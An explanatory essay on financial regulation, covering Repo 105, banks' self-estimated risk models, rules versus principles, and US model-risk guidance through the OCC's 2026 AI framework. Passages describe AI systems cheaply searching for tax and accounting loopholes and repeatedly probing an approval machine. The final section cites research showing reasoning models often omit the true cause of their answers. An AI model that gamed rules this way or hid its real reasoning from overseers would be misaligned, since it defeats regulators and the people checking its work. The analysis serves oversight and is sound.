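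The rating agency KBRA (2024) thinks most of the differences are irrelevant, because funds usually keep a loan until it matures and a sound borrower then repays it in full. That is true for a patient investor in sound loans, but the differences matter more to someone who buys into or leaves a fund at a price based on this quarter's marks.

Low marks can signal trouble. The data company Octus reports that one in five BDC loans marked below 90 stops accruing interest within 15 months. But Sundqvist and Hamilton warn in *Entry pricing or credit deterioration?* that not every low mark reflects new trouble. For loans that a fund acquired at a discount, about three-quarters of the gap between the mark and face value already existed when the fund acquired them.

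### Late markdowns and the race to leave

Some recent failures came with almost no warning in the lenders' valuations. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that BlackRock had cut the value of its loans to Renovo Home Partners, a home-improvement company, from 100 cents on the dollar to zero in little more than a month. In January 2026 one of the lenders, BlackRock TCP Capital, told investors to expect its net assets per share to fall about 19 percent in a single quarter. In *Warning*, the analyst Dubitsky found ten cases at six BDCs of loans valued at 100 cents on the dollar even though the borrower had defaulted on another loan.

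The collapse of the car-parts maker First Brands in September 2025 showed a different weakness. Creditors alleged that the company had raised money more than once on the same customer invoices. If they are right, even a perfect valuation model would have failed, because it would have relied on false documents. Lenders needed a way to check who else had a claim on the invoices, as mortgage buyers once could at the county recorder's office.

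A stale valuation also lets one investor take money from another. Suppose ten investors each own one share of a fund that reports a value of 100 a share, but its loans are worth only 90 a share, or 900 in total. If five investors leave at 100 each, the fund pays out 500 and has 400 left, so the other five shares are worth 80 each. Every investor therefore has a reason to leave before the others. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised this danger in its May 2026 report on private credit, according to PwC. The FSB accepts that quarterly valuations may be adequate in normal times but doubts that they are enough under stress.

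There were signs of the gap by the summer of 2026. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Private credit roundup*, reported on offers to buy investors' shares in private funds for less than their stated value. Webull's *BDC Stocks Signal Growing Doubts Over Private Credit Valuations* noted that BDCs were still valuing their loans well above comparable loans that trade. In October, DiMauro (2026), in *The worry hanging over private credit*, reported investors' allegations that some of Wall Street's best-known firms had inflated their marks. A low share price or exit offer can also reflect an investor's need for cash, so neither proves that the marks are false.

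American regulators have so far relied on existing rules. At an SEC roundtable in March 2026, participants worried about outdated valuations and about managers who value their own assets, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *SEC's Private Markets Roundtable* (2026). On 28 September the SEC's chief accountant and its head of investment management issued a joint staff statement, which created no new duties. The staff told managers to compare their models' results with market evidence and reminded them that late information from a borrower does not excuse a late valuation. The staff also criticized standard wording that hides the important judgments, according to Mondaq's *SEC Calls For Rigor In Private Credit Valuation Practices, Disclosures*. BDO's *SEC Enforcement* describes an enforcement case in which an adviser had reimbursed its funds about $5 million. BDO concludes that a manager cannot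 assume a loan is still worth its purchase price just because the borrower keeps paying.

Prompt marking has a drawback too. In *Stress Testing Private Credit*, Chernenko and Scharfstein (2025) modeled a shock like that of 2008. If funds marked their loans to market without delay, they would have to sell about 14 percent of their assets to satisfy their own lenders. If they could not sell, about half would break the terms of their bank loans, though nearly all would recover if the banks waited. A fund that marks slowly gets this extra time without asking the banks for it. Under prompt marking, the banks would know about the loss and could decide whether to wait.

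### When the model learns for itself

In the examples so far, a person chose the discount rate and could explain the choice. A learned model, which finds patterns in past data, may produce a value from a borrower's figures without using a discount rate.

Such models can be accurate. In *Relative Valuation with Machine Learning* (2023), Paul Geertsema and Helen Lu trained one to value listed American companies, and it was substantially more accurate than traditional methods on companies it had not seen. They also found a way to express each value as a weighted average of the values of similar companies, so an auditor could question, for example, why a software firm counted so heavily in the value of a chain of dentists. *What Makes a Peer?* (2026) examines the choice of comparable companies in private markets, where there are far fewer prices to test that choice against.

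American auditing standards give an auditor three ways to check an estimate, some of which work better than others on a learned model. One is to test the company's own process, including its data and main assumptions. With a learned model, the auditor can still check the data against loan agreements and bank statements. She can also keep a fixed copy of the model, run it again and see whether the value falls when she lowers the borrower's earnings by 10 percent. But she cannot directly dispute an assumption such as "lenders now want 12 percent" if nothing in the model corresponds to it. Even if the model responds sensibly to every change she tries, it may still be wrong about a borrower unlike any in its training data. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty when they require banks to validate their models.

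The auditor can also make her own estimate and compare it with the company's. She doesn't need to understand the company's model to do this, but her own model has to be independent of it. If both models come from the same supplier, or from suppliers that used the same data, they may agree because they share a mistake. Her other option is to look at what happened after the valuation date, such as a sale or a default. That evidence is the hardest to dispute, but for a five-year loan it may not arrive before she has to sign.

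Training data is a particular problem in private credit because few loans trade. A developer would probably have to train the model partly on funds' past marks. If funds with more in-kind income had marked their loans too high, the model could reproduce that bias, and a fund using it could truthfully say that none of its managers had altered the valuation.

A shared model would change what outsiders can learn from comparing funds. Suppose nine funds value the same loan, and each mark typically misses the true value by σ = 5 points, in the sense of a standard deviation. If ρ is the correlation between any two funds' errors, the typical error of their average is:

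σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/9)

When the nine funds' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of their marks typically misses by about 1.7 points. When all nine use one model (ρ = 1), the average typically misses by 5 points, as much as a single mark does. The spread between the marks, which might have led somebody to investigate, also falls to zero.

Dogaru's results suggest that a shared price also does some good. Funds with more in-kind income hardly marked a loan higher when at least three-quarters of its holders reported the identical mark, but the effect was strong when funds set their marks individually. A common model may thus remove the bias from each manager's fee while adding an error that all the funds share. An investor comparing their filings would see the marks move closer together, which would look like an improvement whether the funds had lost a bias or gained a shared error. To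 tell the difference, she would need a value from outside the group, such as a sale or an estimate by someone who had used neither the same model nor the same data.

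## Lehman's repo trades and banks' own risk models: rules and principles under optimisation

A lender that values its own loans has some freedom to choose the value. Lawmakers can limit this freedom with a rule, which fixes a requirement in advance, or with a principle, which states an aim and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether the firm met it. Lawyers often call a principle a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

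### When a rule is worth writing

The usual economic comparison of rules and principles comes from *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (1992). A rule takes more work to write, because officials have to work out in advance what people should do, but less to apply, because firms and courts can look up the answer. A principle takes little work to write, but everyone who wants to follow it and every judge who applies it has to work out what it requires.

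Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 each time someone applies it, while a principle costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 each time.

| Times applied | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,005,000 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,100,000 |

The rule is cheaper if the situation arises more than 1,000 times, including each time a firm asks its lawyer what the law requires. Even a law that seldom reaches court may therefore be worth writing as a rule.

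Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats this as a question about how finely a law sorts different kinds of conduct, which he separates from the question of when the law gets its content. A rule can be detailed, and a judge can apply a principle crudely.

The table leaves out what firms do once they have read the rule. The rule saves $8.1 million at 10,000 uses, but a gap in it that costs the public more than that would cancel the saving.

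Firms look for such gaps when something they want depends on a number. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of programmers who write long, repetitive code because their employer counts lines. Line counts may have been a fair guide to programmers' work before anyone's pay depended on them.

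### How Lehman turned a loan into a sale

In 2007 the figure investors watched most closely at Wall Street's investment banks was leverage, a firm's assets divided by its equity (the owners' stake). At a leverage of 30, a 3.3 percent fall in the value of the assets wipes out the equity. Lehman Brothers wanted to report lower leverage, but many of its property assets were hard to sell without a large loss. Selling them cheaply would also have made people doubt the values it gave to the ones it kept.

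In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) found that Lehman had instead made heavy use of a transaction its staff called Repo 105. The bankruptcy court had appointed him to investigate the firm's September 2008 collapse.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. This is a loan with the securities as collateral, and banks report it as one. To borrow $100, Lehman normally had to hand over about $102 of safe bonds. In a Repo 105 it handed over at least $105 of bonds (or $108 of shares), although the lenders mostly had not asked for the extra. The other terms stayed the same, so Lehman still received the interest on the bonds, paid interest on the cash and had to buy the bonds back, usually within seven to ten days.

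Lehman paid more for this money than an ordinary repo would have cost. It did so because of SFAS 140, the American accounting standard on transfers of financial assets. The standard treated a repo as a loan if the borrower kept control of the securities. One test was whether the borrower held enough cash to replace substantially all of the securities if the lender failed to return them. Under the standard's guidance, enough cash to cover 98 percent of the replacement cost typically passed. The $100 of cash covers 98 percent of the cost of replacing $102 of bonds but only 95 percent of the cost of replacing $105 of bonds, so Lehman reasoned that it had given up control and could report a sale.

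The standard also required the transfer to be a true sale in law. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would say its transfers were true sales. The London firm Linklaters gave an opinion that they were under English law, and Lehman's American units then sent their bonds to Lehman's London affiliate to make the trades there.

To reduce its leverage, Lehman had to both report a sale and use the cash to repay other debts, because the sale alone swapped bonds for an equal amount of cash. The table follows a simplified example in Valukas's report, with the first column calculated from the other two. It leaves out a small asset that Lehman recorded for the extra $5 of bonds.

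| $ billion | Before | After the "sale" | After repaying other debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Cash | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Other assets | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Reported liabilities | 773 | 773 | 723 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Assets divided by equity | 29.6 | 29.6 | 27.8 |

In the last column, Lehman still has to pay $50 billion to get its securities back, so it owes as much as it did at the start. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed the money and bought the securities back, which returned it to the position shown in the first column.

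### What the quarter-end figures hid

Lehman had used Repo 105 since 2001, usually for $20 billion to $25 billion at a time, but it used far more from the middle of 2007. The next table gives its net leverage, the figure it preferred to publish. Net leverage leaves out some assets, such as securities Lehman held as collateral for loans to others.

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
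|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted in its working papers that a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually big enough to matter. Repo 105 lowered Lehman's reported net leverage by between 1.7 and 1.9 at all three dates. Lehman really was shrinking, though. Its reported leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, and would have fallen by 3.9 without the trades.

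The published accounts stated that Lehman treated repos as loans, and its former financial controller, Martin Kelly, told Valukas that even a careful reader of the filings would not have discovered the practice. The board, the rating agencies and the government's supervisors did not know about it. Ernst & Young knew of the accounting policy but did not challenge the filings. Kelly warned two successive finance chiefs that the trades had no substance and could damage the firm's reputation. Bart McDade, who later became Lehman's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email in April 2008. The public learned of it only in March 2010, a year and a half after the bankruptcy.

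Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had complied with SFAS 140, because he thought there were grounds for legal claims even if it had. American disclosure law also requires managers to discuss known commitments that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company. This requirement works as a principle, and an obligation to repay $50 billion within days seems to fall well within it. He found enough evidence to bring claims against several executives for misleading reports and against Ernst & Young for negligence. Ernst & Young defended its work but later paid $99 million to settle with investors.

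The principle therefore covered conduct that the rule may have allowed, but only after someone with legal powers had read Lehman's internal emails. FASB closed this gap in 2011, a decade after Lehman started using it, by removing the cash test from the standard.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank capital rules gave firms a different way to choose their own number. Supervisors require banks to fund part of their lending with equity, called capital, so that shareholders rather than depositors bear the first losses. The first international agreement, made in Basel in 1988, required capital equal to 8% of any loan to an ordinary company, however likely the company was to fail. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without needing extra capital.

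The second agreement, Basel II, came into use in 2007. It let banks with approved models set their capital using their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default within a year. The formula was a rule, but the bank supplied the estimate, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. Enron had exploited similar freedom when it chose the assumptions behind its profits, but under Basel II supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

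Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates on German loans between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted the new approach, but they made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also reported default estimates for loans still under the older, standard approach, where the estimates had no effect on capital.

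| | Models set capital | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest to highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted fewer defaults where a low prediction saved them capital, although more of those borrowers defaulted. They also charged those borrowers more interest, which suggests they knew about the risk. The evidence on interest is thinner, because banks did not report their rates and Behn and colleagues had to work them out for a small part of the sample.

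Averages like these could differ because the two groups contained different borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks in the same year, with one loan already under the new approach and the other not. Both banks were estimating the same thing, since a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. The estimates for loans under the new approach, which affected capital, were 22 to 29 percent lower than those for the other loans.

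The gap was also wider where banks had more to gain. The formula cut capital most steeply at low probabilities of default, which is where the estimates were furthest below actual default rates. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted defaults of 0.06 percent and the actual rate was 0.53 percent. Some of this gap would appear even with unbiased models, because the loans with the lowest estimates include those whose risk was underestimated by chance. But random errors would also make the highest estimates too high, and Behn and colleagues found that defaults exceeded predictions there too. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with more.

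When a loan moved to the new approach, its estimate did not change much, so Behn and colleagues do not think that banks secretly rewrote approved models. The estimates were worst for loans made after the reform. A likely reason is that the models depend partly on judgments, such as how good a company's managers are, and bank staff had less reason to record a bad impression once doing so would raise the capital requirement. Goodhart's law would predict this, because a model fitted to past records becomes less accurate when people change what they record.

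If capital had been based on actual defaults, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent. Supervisors had the right to read and reject the models, but many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters in total. The researchers found the problem more easily by comparing predictions with defaults in the central bank's register. An outsider could do this without understanding the models, but only after borrowers had defaulted.

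### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes these agreements, decided to limit how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of the amount calculated under the standard approach. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

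The German figures give a rough idea of the floor's effect. For the loans with the lowest estimates, the models required 1.9 of capital per 100 of unsecured lending, while actual defaults implied 6.1. If a bank made only such loans, and the standard approach still required 8, the floor would raise the requirement to 5.8. That is close to the 6.1 implied by defaults, but partly by luck, because the floor takes no account of how wrong a bank's models are. A bank at the floor also gains nothing from making its models more optimistic, but it no longer gets much reward for choosing safer borrowers, which was the reason for using models.

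*Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper, argues that if a regulator only tightens capital requirements, more banks may adopt optimistic models to get around them, and banks may end up taking more risk. The more capital a bank must hold for each unit of reported risk, the more it saves with an optimistic estimate. The floor avoids some of this problem by limiting how much capital a bank can save in total.

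### Principles before the run on Northern Rock

One response to cases like these is to regulate by principles instead, and Britain had put more weight on principles than most countries. In the years before the financial crisis, its Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted "principles-based regulation" alongside its detailed rules. The approach was built on eleven broad duties, one of which required a firm to maintain adequate financial resources.

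Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, funded much of its lending with short-term loans from investors. In the summer of 2007 those investors stopped lending. In September Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support, and depositors queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century. The government nationalized it in February 2008.

A bank that could not survive a few months without new borrowing probably did not have adequate resources, so the principle covered the problem, but nobody applied it in time. An internal FSA review published in March 2008 found that the FSA had assigned too few people to supervise the bank and had not pressed its managers hard enough about its weaknesses. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The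 review suggests that this approach also fails when supervisors don't examine the firm closely enough.

Northern Rock also used the rules to its advantage, which complicates the comparison. At the end of June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's own models under Basel II, which reduced the capital it needed. A few weeks later the bank announced a 30 percent increase in its dividend.

### Do executives behave better under a principle?

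Experiments can compare rules and principles more directly by giving people the same case, often a lease, under different standards. For years, American accounting rules let a company keep a lease off its balance sheet if the payments were worth less than 90 percent of the asset's value and the lease met certain other tests. A company could arrange a lease at 89 percent and report no debt. Under international standards, the treatment depended instead on whether the lease passed on substantially all the risks and rewards of owning the asset.

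In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced financial executives to classify a lease when their company would benefit from keeping it off the balance sheet. Executives applying a less precise standard were less likely to keep it off. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) restrained executives under the more precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one. One explanation is that executives who stay under a numerical limit can point to it later, while those who rely on a principle have to worry that a regulator or court will disagree.

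But vague wording can give people more room to justify what they already want. In *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (1995), Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson found that tax professionals interpreted a vague standard in their client's favor. When they faced a stricter numerical standard, they interpreted the evidence in the client's favor instead. So a principle may reduce aggressive reporting only if people expect someone to challenge them. In the experiments, the participants' jobs didn't depend on their answers, and they couldn't spend a year looking for a better way around the standard.

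### When searching for gaps becomes cheap

Lehman staff from accounting, legal, treasury and other departments spent months designing Repo 105. Only a firm with a lot to gain would pay for that work. Suppose a search by lawyers and accountants costs $200,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a gap in the rules. The search is worthwhile only if the gap would save the firm more than $2 million. If AI systems cut the cost of the search to $500, the gap would need to save only a little over $5,000. Many more firms would then search, including in parts of the law that nobody had thought worth searching.

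In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme tested how well language models could do this. They asked models to check known strategies for reducing American tax, fill in missing steps and produce complete strategies of their own. The tests produced a strategy that the researchers considered entirely new. Such a search can therefore succeed, but one discovery is weak evidence of how often it would.

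Models did worse at routine tax work that year. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test from the software company Column Tax, gave them all the information needed to calculate simplified federal income tax returns. Even the best model got fewer than a third of the returns completely right. Common mistakes included misreading tax tables and misjudging who qualified for a benefit. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so these error rates are probably out of date.

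A tool that is too unreliable to file a company's taxes may already be useful for finding ways to avoid them. A tax return is wrong if any line is wrong, but a company looking for gaps in the tax rules can discard 99 bad ideas and profit from one good one.

Governments can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors have also proposed that officials run draft tax laws through an AI system to find gaps before the laws pass. This would probably help, but a firm needs only one serious gap that the government missed. The government also has to agree on a correction and pass it.

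AI could make principles cheaper to apply too. In the first example, applying the principle cost $1,000 each time. If AI advice cut that to $150, and applying the rule still cost $100, the principle would be cheaper for anything that arose fewer than 18,000 times. But AI can also help officials write rules. If it cut the cost of writing the rule from $1 million to $200,000, that threshold would fall to 2,000. So lower costs do not clearly favor rules or principles, and the choice may depend more on which is harder to game.

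### Judging the purpose of a machine's transaction

American tax law already has a principle for arrangements that satisfy the wording of a rule but serve no other purpose. Under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, such a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving that tax.

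Evidence of people's purpose usually comes from their own words. Valukas could quote Lehman employees who wrote that they used Repo 105 to reduce the balance sheet. An AI system that searched thousands of financing structures for the lowest reported leverage might leave no such email. It could have been instructed only to "minimize the cost of meeting our reporting targets", an instruction almost any company might give.

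The cost of a transaction can also reveal its purpose. Lehman could have borrowed from much the same lenders against the same bonds for less, so the extra cost bought only the accounting treatment. A judge could ask whether a firm would have made a trade if it had no effect on tax or reported debt, without having to know how the firm or its software made the decision. An AI system could run that comparison on every large trade. It would catch trades whose extra cost brings only a tax or accounting benefit, but miss those that save tax and are also the cheapest way to do business.

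Somebody would still have to decide the difficult cases, and courts now take years to do so. If firms can produce a new structure every day, a principle deters them only if they expect a ruling before they have spent the gains. Faster judgment by AI would help. In 2026, American bank supervisors made their guidance on models more principles-based, which also gives more work to whoever judges the banks.

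### Directives written by machine

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that technology could remove the need to choose between rules and principles. Lawmakers would state an aim, as they do in a principle. A machine would then predict which conduct best served that aim in each situation and tell people what to do before they acted, giving them the certainty of a rule. Casey and Niblett call these instructions "microdirectives". For instance, a bank about to make a repo trade could send in the terms and learn at once whether to report a loan or a sale. An instruction that took account of the whole transaction would not depend on whether the collateral was worth 102 or 105.

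The bank could also ask again. Lehman kept looking for a favorable legal opinion until it found one in London, but each request took time and money. Suppose the machine wrongly approves one abusive structure in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A firm that submits n structures gets at least one approved with probability:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of finding an error is about 0.3 percent with three attempts and more than 99 percent with 5,000. Real errors would probably cluster, so 5,000 small variations of one idea would have a lower chance of finding one. But a firm that found one error could then find others close to it. The machine's answer would have become a target, as leverage did.

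Officials could make the system harder to game by limiting the number of questions a firm can ask, or by letting a court overrule an approval that a firm had obtained by searching for it. But a firm that might lose its approval later would lack the certainty that makes a microdirective better than a principle.

Lawmakers would also have to state their aims much more exactly than they usually do. When they disagree about how much capital banks need, they can pass a statute that requires "adequate" capital and leave supervisors and courts to decide what that means. For a machine, they would have to specify how much lending to give up for a given reduction in the risk of bank failure. Casey and Niblett recognize that the objective has to come from people. Debating that tradeoff in public might be an advantage, but if lawmakers could not agree, whoever built the system would have to decide for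 them.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale makes a more general objection to automated law in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), where he argues that due process depends on a responsible person giving reasons in language that other people can understand. A lender in an AI-run market would have a practical use for such reasons. A published rule lets the lender check whether a borrower has reported a trade correctly. If the borrower instead has a private instruction for that trade alone, the lender needs to see the instruction to check the accounts, and needs to know the reasons for it to dispute it.

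## Bank model-risk rules from 2011 to 2026, and the demand for explanations

Since 2011, American bank supervisors have wanted someone other than a model's builder to be able to question it. Banks use models to price loans, value securities and, as the German loan data showed, set their own capital requirements. Each use creates model risk, the chance of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed's reference number.

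### What supervisors asked for in 2011

Under SR 11-7, each bank was expected to keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those recently retired. People who had neither built a model nor depended on it were expected to validate it by examining its design, monitoring its performance and comparing its predictions with what happened. The bank was also expected to review each model at least once a year.

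Suppose a model predicts that 2 percent of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year. Validators expect about 20 defaults, give or take 9. If 35 borrowers default, the model is almost certainly too optimistic. This assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession. As with the German estimates, this check works on a model that nobody understands, but it takes a year. Someone who examined the design might have noticed on the first day that the builder had used data only from a boom.

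The guidance called for "effective challenge", which required reviewers with the skill to find a fault, enough independence to look for one, and enough standing to get it fixed. The documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked and where it might fail. These requirements made models legible to a fairly small group, the bank's own reviewers and the government's examiners, but not to shareholders and depositors, who could not see the documentation or the reviews.

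### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan's independent review group approved a model with a serious error. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Bruno Iksil did much of the trading from London, and other traders called him the London Whale.

The office had to keep its value at risk (VaR), the loss the bank expected to exceed on only one day in 20, below a limit. In January 2012 the position pushed the bank over its limit. At the end of that month a new model took effect, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate investigations subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The traders kept adding to the position, whose face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months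 later.

The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had changed, divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8 percent (10/210) instead of 9.5 percent (10/105). In its January 2013 report on the losses, JPMorgan concluded that this error had probably halved the volatility in the model and lowered the VaR. The reviewers had known about the manual spreadsheets and asked for an automated version, but they approved the model without waiting for it and required little testing against past results.

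Outsiders noticed the trouble first. Rival traders saw that someone was distorting prices, and on 6 April Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the Whale. The firms on the other side of the trades disputed JPMorgan's valuations by as much as $690 million. On 10 May the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion and went back to its old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Staff found the division error only after the bank decided to drop the new model. The losses eventually reached about $6.2 billion.

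Prices and counterparties therefore revealed a problem, but only people who could open the spreadsheets could identify it. The model made a growing position look safer when a limit should have stopped it, though it didn't cause the trades to lose money, and managers had ignored other warnings too. The OCC had received notice of the breached limits and the new model but did not investigate. An inventory, a review group and a supervisor were all in place, yet the model did not get the challenge that regulators had called for in SR 11-7 a year earlier.

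### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced it.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
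| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Documentation | A stranger to the model can understand it | "Adequate" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the guidance |
| Departing from the guidance | Examiners could criticize | No criticism for this alone |

The last row probably matters most. Guidance did not have the force of law in 2011 either, but examiners often criticized banks for falling short of it. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 counted as a rule. That finding was about whether the agencies should have sent SR 11-7 to Congress, so it didn't make the guidance enforceable, but it suggests how much weight the guidance carried.

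Under a footnote to SR 26-2, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". But in 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to narrow that phrase largely to practices likely to cause a bank material financial harm, and *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) lists the final standards among the year's changes. An examiner may therefore have little ground to criticize a badly documented model that has not yet lost money.

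The $30 billion threshold excludes most of the more than 4,000 banks in America, although a smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models. SR 26-2 also defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory, but a bank that wanted less scrutiny could argue that less obvious cases fall outside the definition. The OCC's 2021 handbook had discouraged such arguments. According to IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management*, it instructed examiners to look at the risk a method posed, whatever the bank called it. The OCC rescinded the handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance.

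SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge in nearly the same terms but changes how validators may judge a model's design. They can still examine the theory behind it, but where that is impractical they may use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the result, or compare the model with others. This concession is sensible because a validator can ask why a traditional credit score takes off 15 points for a missed payment, but a model made of 1,000 decision trees has no theory to examine in that way. Compared models may share a mistake, as an auditor's second model may share the first one's, though SR 26-2 does tell banks to consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions.

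Models from outside suppliers are harder to examine because the supplier may keep the code and data secret. SR 26-2 still expects the bank to understand the model's design and check its results. But The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that failing to comply with a proposed revision of the wider rules on suppliers would not by itself lead to supervisory action. The proposal follows SR 26-2 in this respect.

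SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies explained that both are "novel and rapidly evolving" and left suitable controls to each bank's own risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, so it covers models that are more complex than a fixed list of rules but are not generative or agentic AI.

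*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still address the risks of generative AI, even though regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly, but objects that the agencies removed it before they had a replacement.

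### The examiners' framework of November 2026

Seven months later the OCC filled part of this gap. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives its examiners a framework for looking at generative and agentic systems. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC had AI help prepare the document, and a person approved it.)

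The OCC's framework sets no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC tells examiners to worry more about what a system can do than how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft memos.

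Under the OCC's supervisory framework for AI, examiners may use seven factors to sort systems into four tiers of risk, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). One factor is explainability, the degree to which a person can be given true reasons for a model's output. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the examiner asks whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for its legal duties, such as telling a borrower why it refused a loan. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier. The framework also recognizes that an opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

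This demand is narrower than SR 11-7's. Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022) reports that an OCC official told Congress that year that a bank whose staff could not explain an AI system might be unable to manage its risk at all. Under the 2026 framework, a lack of explanation is one consideration among several, and it matters most where another law already requires reasons.

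The framework also suggests that banks keep records from which they could reconstruct an important action. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* proposes keeping the inputs, the sources the system consulted, its calls to other software, human approvals and overrides, and any changes to the system. That list is a law firm's advice, not the OCC's wording, but it is a reasonable guide to what an investigator would need.

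Suppose an AI agent freezes a customer's account. A complete log might show that it read an alert, looked up three transfers and sent the instruction to freeze. An examiner could then check whether the alert was false or the agent had exceeded its authority. But the log would not necessarily show why the agent treated those transfers as suspicious. Running the agent again might not help, because the same prompt can produce a different answer and the supplier may have changed the model.

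The agent may also have written out its reasoning, but that is weak evidence of the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and later ones may do better. A bank would still have to test its own system's written reasoning before relying on it.

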